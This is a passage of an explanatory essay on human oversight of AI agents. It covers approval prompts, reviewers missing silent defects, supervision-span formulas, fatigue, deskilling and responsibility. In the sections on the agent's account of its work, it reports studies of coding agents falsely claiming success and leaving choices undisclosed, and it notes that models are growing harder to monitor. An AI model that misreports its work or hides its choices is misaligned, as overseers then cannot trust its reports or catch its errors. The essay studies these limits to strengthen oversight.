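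This suggests that the testers missed most threats because they weren't looking, not because they lacked the knowledge to spot them. But the comparison is imperfect, because the game's players expected threats, met them constantly and lost points for mistakes. They were also volunteers, many of them probably from a technology forum. With so many threats about, they refused readily, which led to false alarms. They blocked one harmless command 59% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Some of the difference from Anthropic's testers is therefore due to the players' greater readiness to refuse rather than to closer reading.

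The game also shows that attention is not always enough. Players missed 35% of the commands that would have accessed things outside the agent's task, three times the rate for obviously destructive commands. Nearly two thirds of players approved the most-missed command, which had a familiar name. The log just above the prompt showed what that command would do, but players had to read it and connect it with the request within a minute. For some commands, the right answer depended on how a particular developer had set up her computer, which the game did not show.

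Misses declined over the first few commands and rose again towards the end of a run. scalex.dev interprets the rise as a sign of fatigue, but acknowledges that players may just have been rushing to beat the clock. A one-minute run is very short for the kind of vigilance decrement that Mackworth measured over two hours.

For blatant dangers, then, the main obstacle seems to be staying attentive through many harmless prompts. But even full attention to all 900 emails might not reveal the problem with the bookkeeper's merge rule, because each prompt would show a real customer, a correct address and a tidy invoice. An automated check would probably not block the emails either. A single prompt before the merge, listing the pairs of accounts the agent was about to join, would have let her check something she knows about.

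## Reviewing finished work

A reviewer of finished work has to decide where to look, whereas an approval prompt shows the user which action to judge. The reviewer did not build the work, so she doesn't know which parts were difficult or where the agent had to make a choice. The work also looks complete, as the bookkeeper's 900 invoices do, and may pass every check she thinks of.

Suppose she adds up the invoices and compares the result with the total charges in the two old billing systems. The totals match, because moving a charge from one customer to another doesn't change the sum. Her two wrong merges are *silent defects*, errors in finished work that no test, warning or visible failure reveals.

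How far a passed check should reassure her depends on how likely it was to fail if something was wrong. With *p* again as the chance of an error and *d* as the chance that the check finds it, the chance that work which passed still contains an error is

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

as long as the check never fails correct work. If *p* is 10%, passing a check that exposes 90% of errors brings the chance down to about 1%. Comparing the totals exposes no wrong merges at all, so the chance of one is still 10% afterwards.

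### An experiment with hidden errors

*Looks Fine to Me*, published in October 2026 by researchers at the National University of Singapore and the MIT Media Lab, is the most detailed study of how people review an agent's finished work. It began with interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake or when the tool had been doing well. Some did this deliberately. Others noticed only later, and one said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". Another started paying attention again only after an AI cited a nonexistent article. Several kept prompting and approving without thinking about the content, so a long exchange with an agent did not mean they had reviewed its work carefully.

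In interviews, people can only report lapses they have noticed, so the researchers ran an experiment with 36 people aged 19 to 35 who knew at least basic Python programming. Each completed six short tasks, such as building class lists from check-in records, with an agent that wrote the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect in two, and had a blatant defect in the other two. Each blatant defect made the automatic checks fail and came with a comment pointing out the problem.

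Participants had to get the checks to pass before handing in their work, but were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, so effective oversight was possible. They saw their results after three tasks, then did three more.

Each participant received four programs that passed the checks at the first attempt. Two were correct and two had silent defects, but participants did not know the proportion.

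The study distinguishes three dimensions of oversight.

| Dimension | Meaning | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Perceived oversight** | How carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the agent's work | Their ratings of their own confidence and thoroughness, from 1 to 5 |
| **Behavioural oversight** | What they visibly did to seek or evaluate evidence beyond the agent's first output | Reading code, rereading requirements, running tests, questioning the agent |
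| **Effective oversight** | Whether they found and fixed the planted defect | Resolved or unresolved |

### Confidence, time and skill

Participants resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome. For 34 (79%) of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the program met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their results after the first three tasks did not make their confidence noticeably more accurate.

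Their ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they had succeeded. However, they gave these ratings afterwards, so finding the defect may have led them to think they had been more thorough.

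People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone into repairs, so the difference does not show that more time would have helped the others. Successful reviewers also spent more of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Typing speed did not distinguish successful reviewers from unsuccessful ones, and neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements did so reliably.

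More skilled programmers resolved a larger share of their silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that firms should choose reviewers for their knowledge of the work rather than their familiarity with the tool.

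### How a check misses the error

One task resembles the bookkeeper's job. The agent had to write a program that totals each member's charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The flawed version also ignored refunds. If a member paid $40 and later got a full refund, the total should be zero, but this program gives $40.

A participant who runs only the required check sees it pass. She might also rerun the supplied example or ask the agent to "check the code", but these generic checks may never involve a refund. Testing a cancelled charge is better because it reflects some thought about the requirements, but the program handles cancelled charges correctly. She exposes the error only if she enters a charge and an equal refund, or reads the relevant line of code. Even then, she might see $40 and assume that the program records refunds somewhere else.

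The researchers traced all 71 cases through these stages.

| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Made only generic checks | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that was not the problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Resolved the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and in 26 of those they resolved it. The hardest part was apparently thinking of the right test. One successful participant noticed that "The supplied example did not test case-insensitive behavior", so they tested it. Another participant ran the test cases and the required check, and "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Developers elsewhere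 also take the shortcut of trusting passed tests.

Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They went beyond the required check about 92% of the time in both rounds, but in the second their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. But by the second round they had seen which of their first three programs had failed. One said this suggested that "there might be a trap in the questions". Ordinary work rarely provides such feedback. The bookkeeper will learn of a wrong merge only if a customer complains, and a customer whose bill is too low may not complain.

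Some defects were much harder to find than others. Nine of 12 participants resolved the refund error, but only one of 12 resolved an error in a scheduling program that merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended. Average confidence was 4.5 on the first task and 4.1 on the second. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

### After a visible failure

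A blatant defect seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a blatant one, participants resolved 12 of 24 (50%). When a correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11 (9.1%). The researchers suggest that a single success was enough to restore people's trust.

This result is fragile because the 11 cases came from only six people. It is also odd that the rate fell as low as 9%. Participants who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure resolved about 39%, so if the failure gave people a boost that then wore off, the rate should have fallen back to roughly that level. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but chance could still account for much of it. Overall, participants did about equally well whether the visible failure came before or after the silent defect.

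The experiment has other limits. The tasks were short, and the researchers planted the errors and controlled the agent. Two thirds of the tasks contained a defect, far more than most users of current agents would expect. People tend to miss rare errors more often than common ones, so reviewers at work might do worse. But one participant put in less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes", and people may check more carefully when their own customers are involved.

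### Professional reviewers

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested a more experienced group. Two thirds of their 86 participants were professional developers. Each participant judged ten AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result. Assertions are themselves checks, and developers may review them to avoid reading the whole program.

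The programmers recognised 74% of correct assertions but only 49% of incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. In signal detection theory, these rates give a sensitivity *d′* of about 0.6. The volunteers who judged an agent's proposed actions from a short description reached 1.3, though on a very different task. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience improved accuracy, which casts some doubt on the link with skill described in *Looks Fine to Me*.

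In one example, the program had to list the elements that two lists share, without repeating any. The incorrect assertion failed on correct results when a shared element appeared twice in the first list. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. But the result is still a warning to anybody who asks an agent to test its own work, as some participants in the other experiment did, because the reviewer then has to judge the tests as well.

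This study also helps explain the difference in time. Programmers took 123 seconds on average when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. They had nothing to repair, so they spent the extra 26 seconds on evaluation, although they may have used part of that time to confirm a suspicion they already had.

Doctors face a similar task when they review AI-drafted replies to patients. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians each received 18 patient messages with drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Epocrates, a medical information service, the physicians sent 35 to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 did not address the errors adequately. The range of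 13 to 15 presumably reflects separate counts for each error, since the trade publication Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

Physicians appear to have left each error in place 65 to 75% of the time and, in roughly three cases in ten, to have edited the draft but still left the error in. An observer would have counted those edits as behavioural oversight. Perceived oversight was also high, as 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. The group was small and the patients were fictitious, but the physicians were reviewing material from their own profession, so unfamiliarity with the subject can't explain the misses.

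Doctors catch some errors in AI drafts more reliably than others. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted notes. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, and all but the least experienced of the six physicians removed this from their final notes. This was a single error, but it was a specific claim that a reader could check against the patient's record.

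A reader has nothing to compare an omission against, so she has to notice by herself that something is missing. The same audit found six omissions. When physicians wrote the corresponding notes by hand, they left out the same item in 21 of 36 cases, which suggests that most of these details mattered little. Other omissions may matter more. *For the record*, a review of AI in clinical documentation, warns that AI-drafted notes read fluently but can contain omissions and inventions serious enough to change a patient's treatment. The fault in the bookkeeper's summary is also an omission, since everything the summary does include may be true.

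*From authoring to editing*, which proposes a training framework for doctors who use such tools, points out that human review protects patients only if reviewers actually do it and are competent at it. It argues that published studies of these tools in use have established neither condition, because they mostly measure time saved and workload. In the programming experiment, some extra review took place in 65 of 71 cases, so the greater problem there was a lack of competence in choosing what to test.

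### The agent's account of its work

A reviewer with little time will start with the agent's summary, but a half-page summary of 140 steps omits most of them, and the agent chooses which to include. If the agent has misunderstood a requirement, its summary will probably repeat the misunderstanding. For example, the agent that ignored refunds could report that it had "handled refunds and cancellations", and this would match its understanding of the task.

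Better explanations may not help people judge finished work. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, each programmer saw most assertions with a plain-English comment and some without one. Even accurate comments did not significantly improve the programmers' judgment. Most summaries of long tasks leave things out, and comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions made the programmers more confident than no comment at all (4.25 compared with 3.99 on a scale from 0 to 5). Their accuracy was 54% with these incomplete comments and 63% without comments, though Kaufman and Murali treat the difference in accuracy as anecdotal.

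Agents also report success when they have not succeeded. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions, more than a quarter of them from the SWE-chat collection. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done, and kept 16,118. In 22.6% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by claiming too early that it was finished. Some agents said an upload or a test had succeeded when the next turn showed it had not.

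Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less often per user message, but a growing share of their objections concerned inaccurate reports by agents. This means that the problem shrank less than others, if it shrank at all, not that agents misreported more often. Among the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, 91.5% required the developer to push back, and agents corrected themselves without prompting in only 3%. Tang and colleagues counted an episode only if the developer had objected, which favours this result. This rule also excludes every false report that the developer believed, so the data contain no defects that went unnoticed.

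Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026), so reading the agent's reasoning instead of its summary is less promising than it used to be.

### Choices that nobody mentions

The choices an agent leaves unmentioned are not always errors. An agent that analyses a survey may drop incomplete records, which is often reasonable but changes which people the result describes. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied such choices in software work, where an agent can make decisions that affect the outcome without pointing them out to the user.

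The researchers first showed that ordinary tests can miss many changes to a program. With the help of AI, they made 500 alterations to existing programs that contradicted the programs' documentation but still passed their existing tests. In one example, a scoring program that should accept only exact answers instead accepts answers with a similar meaning. Because the researchers looked for changes that would pass, the number doesn't indicate how often agents make such changes.

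Sun and colleagues also tested eight language models on 100 real coding sessions. The models read the record of each session up to the user's feedback and had to identify the choice that the user should have had a chance to verify. With the original record, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34 to 55% of sessions, depending on the model. The average for three of the models fell from 67% for the shortest third of the records to 42% for the longest. Displays that link claims to evidence improved most of these scores. No people took the test, but someone with only a few minutes to review a long record would probably find it difficult too.

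Agents can disclose more when the right procedure prompts them. Sun and colleagues gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, five research tasks based on documented problems. Without an added review step, Codex disclosed the main issue in none of them. In one task, its tests of a connection to an online service had passed using a stored response, so nobody knew whether the live connection worked. In another, an apparent improvement came from training on material derived from the validation data, which should have been kept aside for testing. Codex found and disclosed the main issue in all five tasks when the review step told it to look for unspecified choices, changes of plan and unsupported conclusions.

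The five selected cases suggest that users should ask the agent specific questions. A user who asks "Is this correct?" may only get the agent's claim of success again. She could instead ask "Which decisions did you make that I had not specified, and what evidence supports each one?", which would give her something to check. The answer would still be the agent's own account, so she would have to compare at least the important items with the records or the finished work. The cases can't show how often this would work, or how many harmless choices the agent would report along with the important ones.

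## How much one person can supervise, and what it does to them

Suppose the bookkeeper now reads the list of merged accounts every time, which takes her ten minutes. Her firm then gives her a second agent to chase late payers and a third to order stock. If the firm keeps adding agents, they will eventually finish work faster than she can check it, and she will run out of attention. Her *span of supervision* is the number of agents or tasks she can oversee before performance falls. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes oversight of agents as a problem of allocating attention rather than giving commands.

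### A formula from robotics

Roboticists faced this problem when they wanted one person to run several robots. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich call the number of robots a person can run effectively *fan-out* (FO). It depends on *neglect time* (NT) and *interaction time* (IT). Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working properly again.

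Each robot goes through a cycle of NT + IT and occupies the person for IT of it, so it takes up a share IT/(NT + IT) of her time. She has no time left when these shares add up to one. The most robots she can run is therefore

FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

For an office agent, NT is roughly the length of a run, and IT is the time it takes to review the result and give the next instruction. If a run takes 20 minutes and each review takes five, the bookkeeper can keep five agents going, because she has time to deal with the other four while one works.

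Suppose a better agent works for 30 minutes but returns more work, so each review takes 15. It needs her attention for 15 of every 45 minutes, and her span falls to three, because run time has grown 1.5 times while review time has tripled. Longer independent work increases the span only if NT grows by a larger factor than IT. To keep five of the better agents going, she would have to review each run in seven and a half minutes.

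These figures assume that the bookkeeper does nothing but supervise, without a break. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008), a study of people who supervise drones, cites research in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. The bookkeeper also has her own job and might have only a quarter of her day to supervise agents.

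| | 20-minute runs, 5-minute reviews | 30-minute runs, 15-minute reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Share of her time per agent | 20% | 33% |
| Span with all of her time | 5 | 3 |
| Span with 70% of her time | 3 | 2 |
| Span with 25% of her time | 1 | 0 |

The zero means she could not keep up with even one of the better agents. It would have to wait until she was free, or she would have to cut her reviews short.

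### Why the formula is optimistic

The formula treats neglect time and interaction time as separate, but Olsen and Goodrich warn that each affects the other. They imagine a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so much effort that its user would be worse off. A user who distrusts a robot also steps in earlier, which shortens neglect time even though the robot has not changed.

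Interaction time also grows with the number of robots. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to attend to, catching up with its situation, planning its next action, and turning the plan into instructions. They think the need to catch up is probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. Suppose the bookkeeper needs five minutes per review with one agent, and each additional agent adds a minute to every review because she has to recall which job this was and what she had asked for. With four agents, each review takes eight minutes and the formula gives a limit of 3.5 agents. She can therefore supervise only three, rather than the five she could supervise if every review took five minutes.

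Software can help her choose where to look, but it can also direct her attention to the wrong place. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a guard who watches security cameras. If the system shows each camera in turn, a fast intruder may slip past. If it shows the cameras with the most movement, on a windy night it shows waving trees. A dashboard that ranked agents by error messages would have a similar weakness. The agent that merged the wrong accounts reported no errors, so it would have appeared at the bottom of the list.

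### Problems that wait for attention

Two agents may need the bookkeeper at the same moment, or one may need her without her knowing. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time (WT) to the formula:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each of the 20-minute agents waits an average of five minutes for its five-minute review, the span drops from five to three.

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting times in a simulated strike on enemy air defences. Twelve people, nine of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four drones in two half-hour sessions. The drones flew by themselves, but people had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. Each person used one of four displays, which ranged from a table of times to a system that armed and fired by itself unless the person objected within 30 seconds.

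Problems that nobody had noticed caused most of the waiting, 63% in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. For example, people forgot to fire at a target and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a danger zone without trying to redirect it. Including waiting time lowered the calculated limit on the number of drones by 36 to 67%, depending on the display. The drop was 36% even with the display that fired automatically, which should have left people plenty of time to watch.

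Another display highlighted busy periods in advance and recommended changes to the schedule. Its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. In the harder session, they did not control their four drones effectively. An aid that gives supervisors another task can therefore distract them from what they are supervising.

Only three people used each display, so the exact percentages mean little. Cummings and Mitchell also present their formula as an upper limit rather than a prediction, and caution against applying the results to other fields. Unnoticed problems probably play a similar role with agents, and may do more harm. A circling drone wastes time, but an agent with a wrong merge rule keeps preparing invoices, each of which adds to the repair work.

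### Agents in military command

When Cummings and Mitchell wrote, it took several people to operate one drone, and military planners wanted one person to operate several. In the simulations Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, one operator controlled from one to 12 aircraft. The range is wide partly because directing an aircraft's mission takes much less attention than flying it.

AI agents are now entering military command. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent Network, which the US Department of War launched in June 2026. Its agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

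The fan-out formula fits such a system poorly because it assumes that the agents work independently, so that the supervisor can check them one at a time. Richard and colleagues point out that outputs can be valid separately but conflict when combined. Suppose one agent assigns a tanker aircraft to a strike, and another assigns the same tanker to a rescue. Each plan looks sound, and only somebody who compares them will see the problem. Five plans can be paired in ten ways and ten plans in 45, so the work of finding conflicts grows much faster than the number of agents.

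The number of agents may not stay fixed either. An agent can delegate work to subagents that joined the system after it was certified, so a commander who believes she supervises five agents may have 20. Richard and colleagues warn that such delegation leaves less time between a failure and its consequences. Neglect time can also change without anybody altering the software. An agent that accumulates memories is not quite the same system a few weeks later, so a test that found it safe to leave alone for 20 minutes may no longer apply.

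Richard and colleagues conclude that having an operator present does not guarantee human oversight. They base this on a review of 240 documented testing practices and on interviews with experts, not on measurements of commanders at work. They identify how well people can supervise these systems as a problem but leave assessing it to later research, because that requires experiments with human operators and a stable baseline for the system's performance. Their review therefore gives no figure for how many agents a commander can oversee.

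### How much there is to read

For office agents, the reading part of interaction time is easy to estimate. A turn of Claude Code produces about 2,400 words on average, which takes ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute, an ordinary pace for silent reading. If four agents each finish one turn, the user needs 40 minutes to read everything once. That excludes the time needed to test the work, compare it with the original files and think about what might be missing.

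If each of the four agents works for 30 minutes per turn, reading takes up all of her time, because 30/10 + 1 = 4. Most runs are far shorter. The median for Claude Code is 45 seconds, which gives 0.75/10 + 1, or about 1.1, so reading the full output of one agent would take nearly all of her time.

People who run several agents at once must therefore be reading much less than that. Olsen and Goodrich show how to turn the formula round and estimate interaction time from the number of agents a person keeps going:

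IT = NT/(FO − 1)

A developer who keeps four agents busy with 45-second runs has 15 seconds for each review. That is enough to read 60 words, or 2.5% of an average turn.

This overstates the problem somewhat. The average is probably well above the output of a typical 45-second run, because a few long turns can raise it a lot. Users may also be able to skip some of the output, such as long passages of unchanged code. But the code they do need to check takes longer to read than prose. Even if only a tenth of the output mattered, reading it would take a minute per turn, four times as long as the developer has.

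The calculation also shows how a span can look larger than it is. A manager who counts running agents would say this developer has a span of four, whether or not she is still finding the agents' errors.

### Fatigue

Francesco Bonacci, the founder of a software company, said that handing every new idea to an agent left him with a pile of half-finished projects that he was too overwhelmed to complete or make sense of. Rogelberg (2026) quotes him in *'AI brain fry' is real*, alongside a survey that tried to measure such experiences.

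*When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, by Bedard, Kropp and colleagues from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, reports a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. The researchers asked whether people had ever experienced mental fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. Of those who used AI, 14% said yes, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). Some described a buzzing feeling or a mental fog, with slower decisions and headaches. After going back and forth with AI for a long time, one finance director could no longer tell whether the result made sense and had to leave it until the next day.

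Workers whose AI tasks required a lot of oversight reported more strain than those whose tasks required little.

| Reported strain | Difference with high oversight |
|---|---|
| Mental effort | 14% more |
| Mental fatigue | 12% more |
| Information overload | 19% more |

Reported productivity was highest among people who used three AI tools and fell sharply among those who used four or more. Of the people with "brain fry", 34% intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of those without it.

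All of these figures are self-reported by workers, and the survey shows only that oversight and strain are correlated. Demanding jobs may involve more of both, with or without AI. Respondents also had to judge for themselves whether AI had caused their tiredness, and the question combined oversight with ordinary use. The drop after three tools is weak evidence of how many agents a person can supervise, because someone with four tools may mainly be switching between programs, while someone with one tool may be running ten agents in it. BCG may also have a commercial interest in its finding that training and support from managers reduced the problem, since it advises companies on how to introduce AI.

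Even if oversight causes the strain, work can be less tiring without being better supervised. Rogelberg's example of high oversight is reading and interpreting AI-written text, and his example of low oversight is an agent that completes administrative tasks. People may find the second kind of work easier because they check less of it. The bookkeeper who opens five of the 900 invoices before sending them all will feel less tired than one who reads the list of merged accounts.

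Rogelberg also describes an eight-month study led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. They found that AI tools at a 200-person US technology firm could increase an employee's workload, which later led to more burnout. A study of this length can observe changes that a single survey cannot, although one firm may not be typical.

How much time people spend on such work is also uncertain. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) reports a survey of 6,000 people in the US, the UK and Australia who work mostly on computers. They estimated that they spent 6.4 hours a week on "botsitting", which was 37% of their time with AI and slightly more than they spent using it to do actual work. They also said AI saved them 11 hours a week, which leaves 4.6 hours if they had not already deducted botsitting. However, botsitting includes supplying background information, cleaning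 up and switching between tools as well as supervising outputs, so supervision alone takes less time. Glean, which sells software that supplies AI tools with a company's background information, attributes much of the burden to a lack of such information.

The span formula treats interaction time as constant, but fatigue can lengthen it. If a tired bookkeeper needs ten minutes for a review that took five in the morning, her span falls from five agents to three. She may instead keep to five minutes and notice less, as people answering approval prompts appear to do late in a session. The firm would then see five agents busy all day and have no sign that she checked the afternoon's work less well.

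### Ironies of automation

Operators of automated systems can also lose skills through lack of practice. Sleep does not restore these skills, though it may cure fatigue. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, then rely on people to take over when the automation fails. Such failures tend to be unusual and difficult, so the operator needs more skill than she did for the routine work, but she gets less practice because the automation now does that work.

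Bainbridge also saw that the first people to supervise an automated process may hide the problem, because they used to run it by hand and can draw on that experience. Their successors never had it. Our bookkeeper knows that two firms with the same name and postcode are different customers because she has dealt with both for years. Somebody who joins after the firm starts using agents may know the customers only as database rows, and could read the list of merged accounts without noticing anything wrong.

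The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and may eventually lose her sense of when a clause is missing. The worry is plausible because reviewers have particular trouble with omissions, but the article presents no measurements of lawyers.

### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi apply Bainbridge's reasoning to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that overseeing an agent takes knowledge of the task, critical judgment and sustained attention. People keep up the first two by looking for evidence, considering alternatives and solving problems, which is the work they hand to the agent. The longer they delegate it, the less able they become to judge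 the results. Beginners may never acquire the necessary skills.

Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself through training. Developers often use people's approvals and ratings to improve a model. If a tired or unskilled overseer approves a confident summary that is easy to skim, the developer counts the approval as a success, and later versions may produce more summaries like it. Errors would then be harder to notice, and approvals even less informative. This could happen without any developer intending it, as long as developers reward approval without checking whether the approved work was correct. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

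One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user is expected to authorise, which requires following its plan as it unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt quickly enough, because agents are changing so fast. The difference between the two tools shows that adapting to agents is harder, but not that people will fail to adapt.

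Others expect better explanations and records to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but they expect the user to lose the judgment she needs to evaluate an explanation. Their reply is persuasive for long explanations of an agent's reasoning, but less so for a list of merged accounts, which the bookkeeper can check as long as she still knows the customers.

Another objection is that well-aligned models will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such models, and that training on human preferences depends on the same raters whose judgment may be getting worse. This reply applies only to training that relies on human ratings. A developer who tests a model's work against known answers depends less on tired raters.

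The paper's evidence is more mixed than its slogan suggests. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. They call this initial evidence, and the weaker connectivity could mean only that the writers were doing less of the work. To show a lasting loss, researchers would have to test what people can still do without the model.

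### Colonoscopy before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four centres in Poland introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The tool helps doctors detect these growths during the examination. After its introduction, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used the tool, so some examinations were still done without it.

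| | Before the centres introduced AI | After they introduced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Share in which the doctor found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |

Doctors found adenomas in six fewer patients out of every 100. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned to work unaided. The size of the drop is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, but the interval excludes zero. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex.

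The study was observational, however, and AI was not the only thing that changed. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those done with and without the tool. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not record. A comparison with similar centres that never introduced AI would have helped rule out such explanations.

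Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have changed their habits, for example by searching less actively because they were used to the tool highlighting growths. That would be just as bad for patients at the time but easier to reverse. The researchers did not test whether detection recovered after a period without AI, so we cannot tell which happened.

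### Does this apply to people who supervise agents?

The colonoscopy study measured how well doctors did a task by themselves after working with AI, not how well they noticed the AI's mistakes, which is the skill a supervisor needs. The study's tool marked growths while the doctor did the examination, whereas an agent does most of the task itself. An agent's user therefore gets less practice at the task and might lose more skill. But the user may also gain practice in reviewing, and nobody can infer from the colonoscopy results which effect is larger.

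Skill loss from supervising agents is therefore an inference, and no study discussed here has measured it directly. The inference has some support from *Looks Fine to Me*, in which more skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects, so a programmer who lost skill through years of delegation might well resolve fewer. But that experiment compared different people and did not follow anyone over time.

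People use agents enough that they could lose skills. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, and in a separate survey its staff said they used Claude in 60% of their work. Neither figure shows that anyone has become less skilled, and an engineer who uses an agent to understand unfamiliar code may even learn from it.

A direct test would randomly assign some bookkeepers to delegate their account merges to an agent for six months and others to keep doing them by hand. Afterwards, both groups would merge a set of accounts without help and review an agent's merge with planted errors. If the first group did worse only at the unaided merge, they would have lost a skill that matters mainly when the agent is unavailable. If they also missed more of the planted errors, delegation would have made them worse supervisors. The experiment would not address Bainbridge's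 concern about the later generation, because everyone in it would have learned to merge accounts by hand.

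## Who is held responsible, and what the law asks of the overseer

Suppose one of the wrongly merged customers calls to ask why it was billed for another firm's goods. The agent chose the merge rule, the bookkeeper approved the invoices, her manager decided to use the agent, and a software company built it. All of them are *causally responsible*, meaning the bill would probably have been right if any one of them had acted differently. *Moral responsibility*, which makes somebody deserve blame, usually also requires control over what happened and some knowledge of it. The bookkeeper had little control over the merge rule and knew little about it. *Legal responsibility* is whatever the law attaches to an act or a role, such as a duty to pay compensation, and it can fall on somebody who did nothing wrong. In many countries, for example, an employer must pay for damage its staff cause in the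 course of their work.

Responsibility for a task concerns the work someone is expected to do, whereas blame concerns a failure that has already happened. A bookkeeper is responsible for the invoices because it is her job to get them right, but she may deserve little blame for an error if nobody gave her the time or information to find it. A firm that declares a human responsible for everything its AI agents produce has assigned a task, but it has not made the task feasible or settled who deserves blame when it goes wrong.

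### Blaming nobody or blaming the nearest person

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines could leave nobody to blame. We hold people responsible for a machine, he reasoned, because they control it. The manufacturer controls its design, and the operator controls how it runs. But if a machine keeps learning in use, neither can predict what it will do. If nobody has enough control, it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines or accept a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

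One reply is that a person can be answerable for a kind of error without having foreseen the particular case. Nobody at the software company knew that the agent would match these customers by name and postcode, but they could have known that an agent told to merge accounts without a rule would make one up. Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of an elevator that malfunctions and injures its passengers. The manufacturer, the maintenance company or even the user may bear responsibility, although no human decided anything at the moment of the accident. An ordinary elevator does not learn, so the example doesn't fully answer Matthias, but it shows that accountability doesn't require a human to have made each decision.

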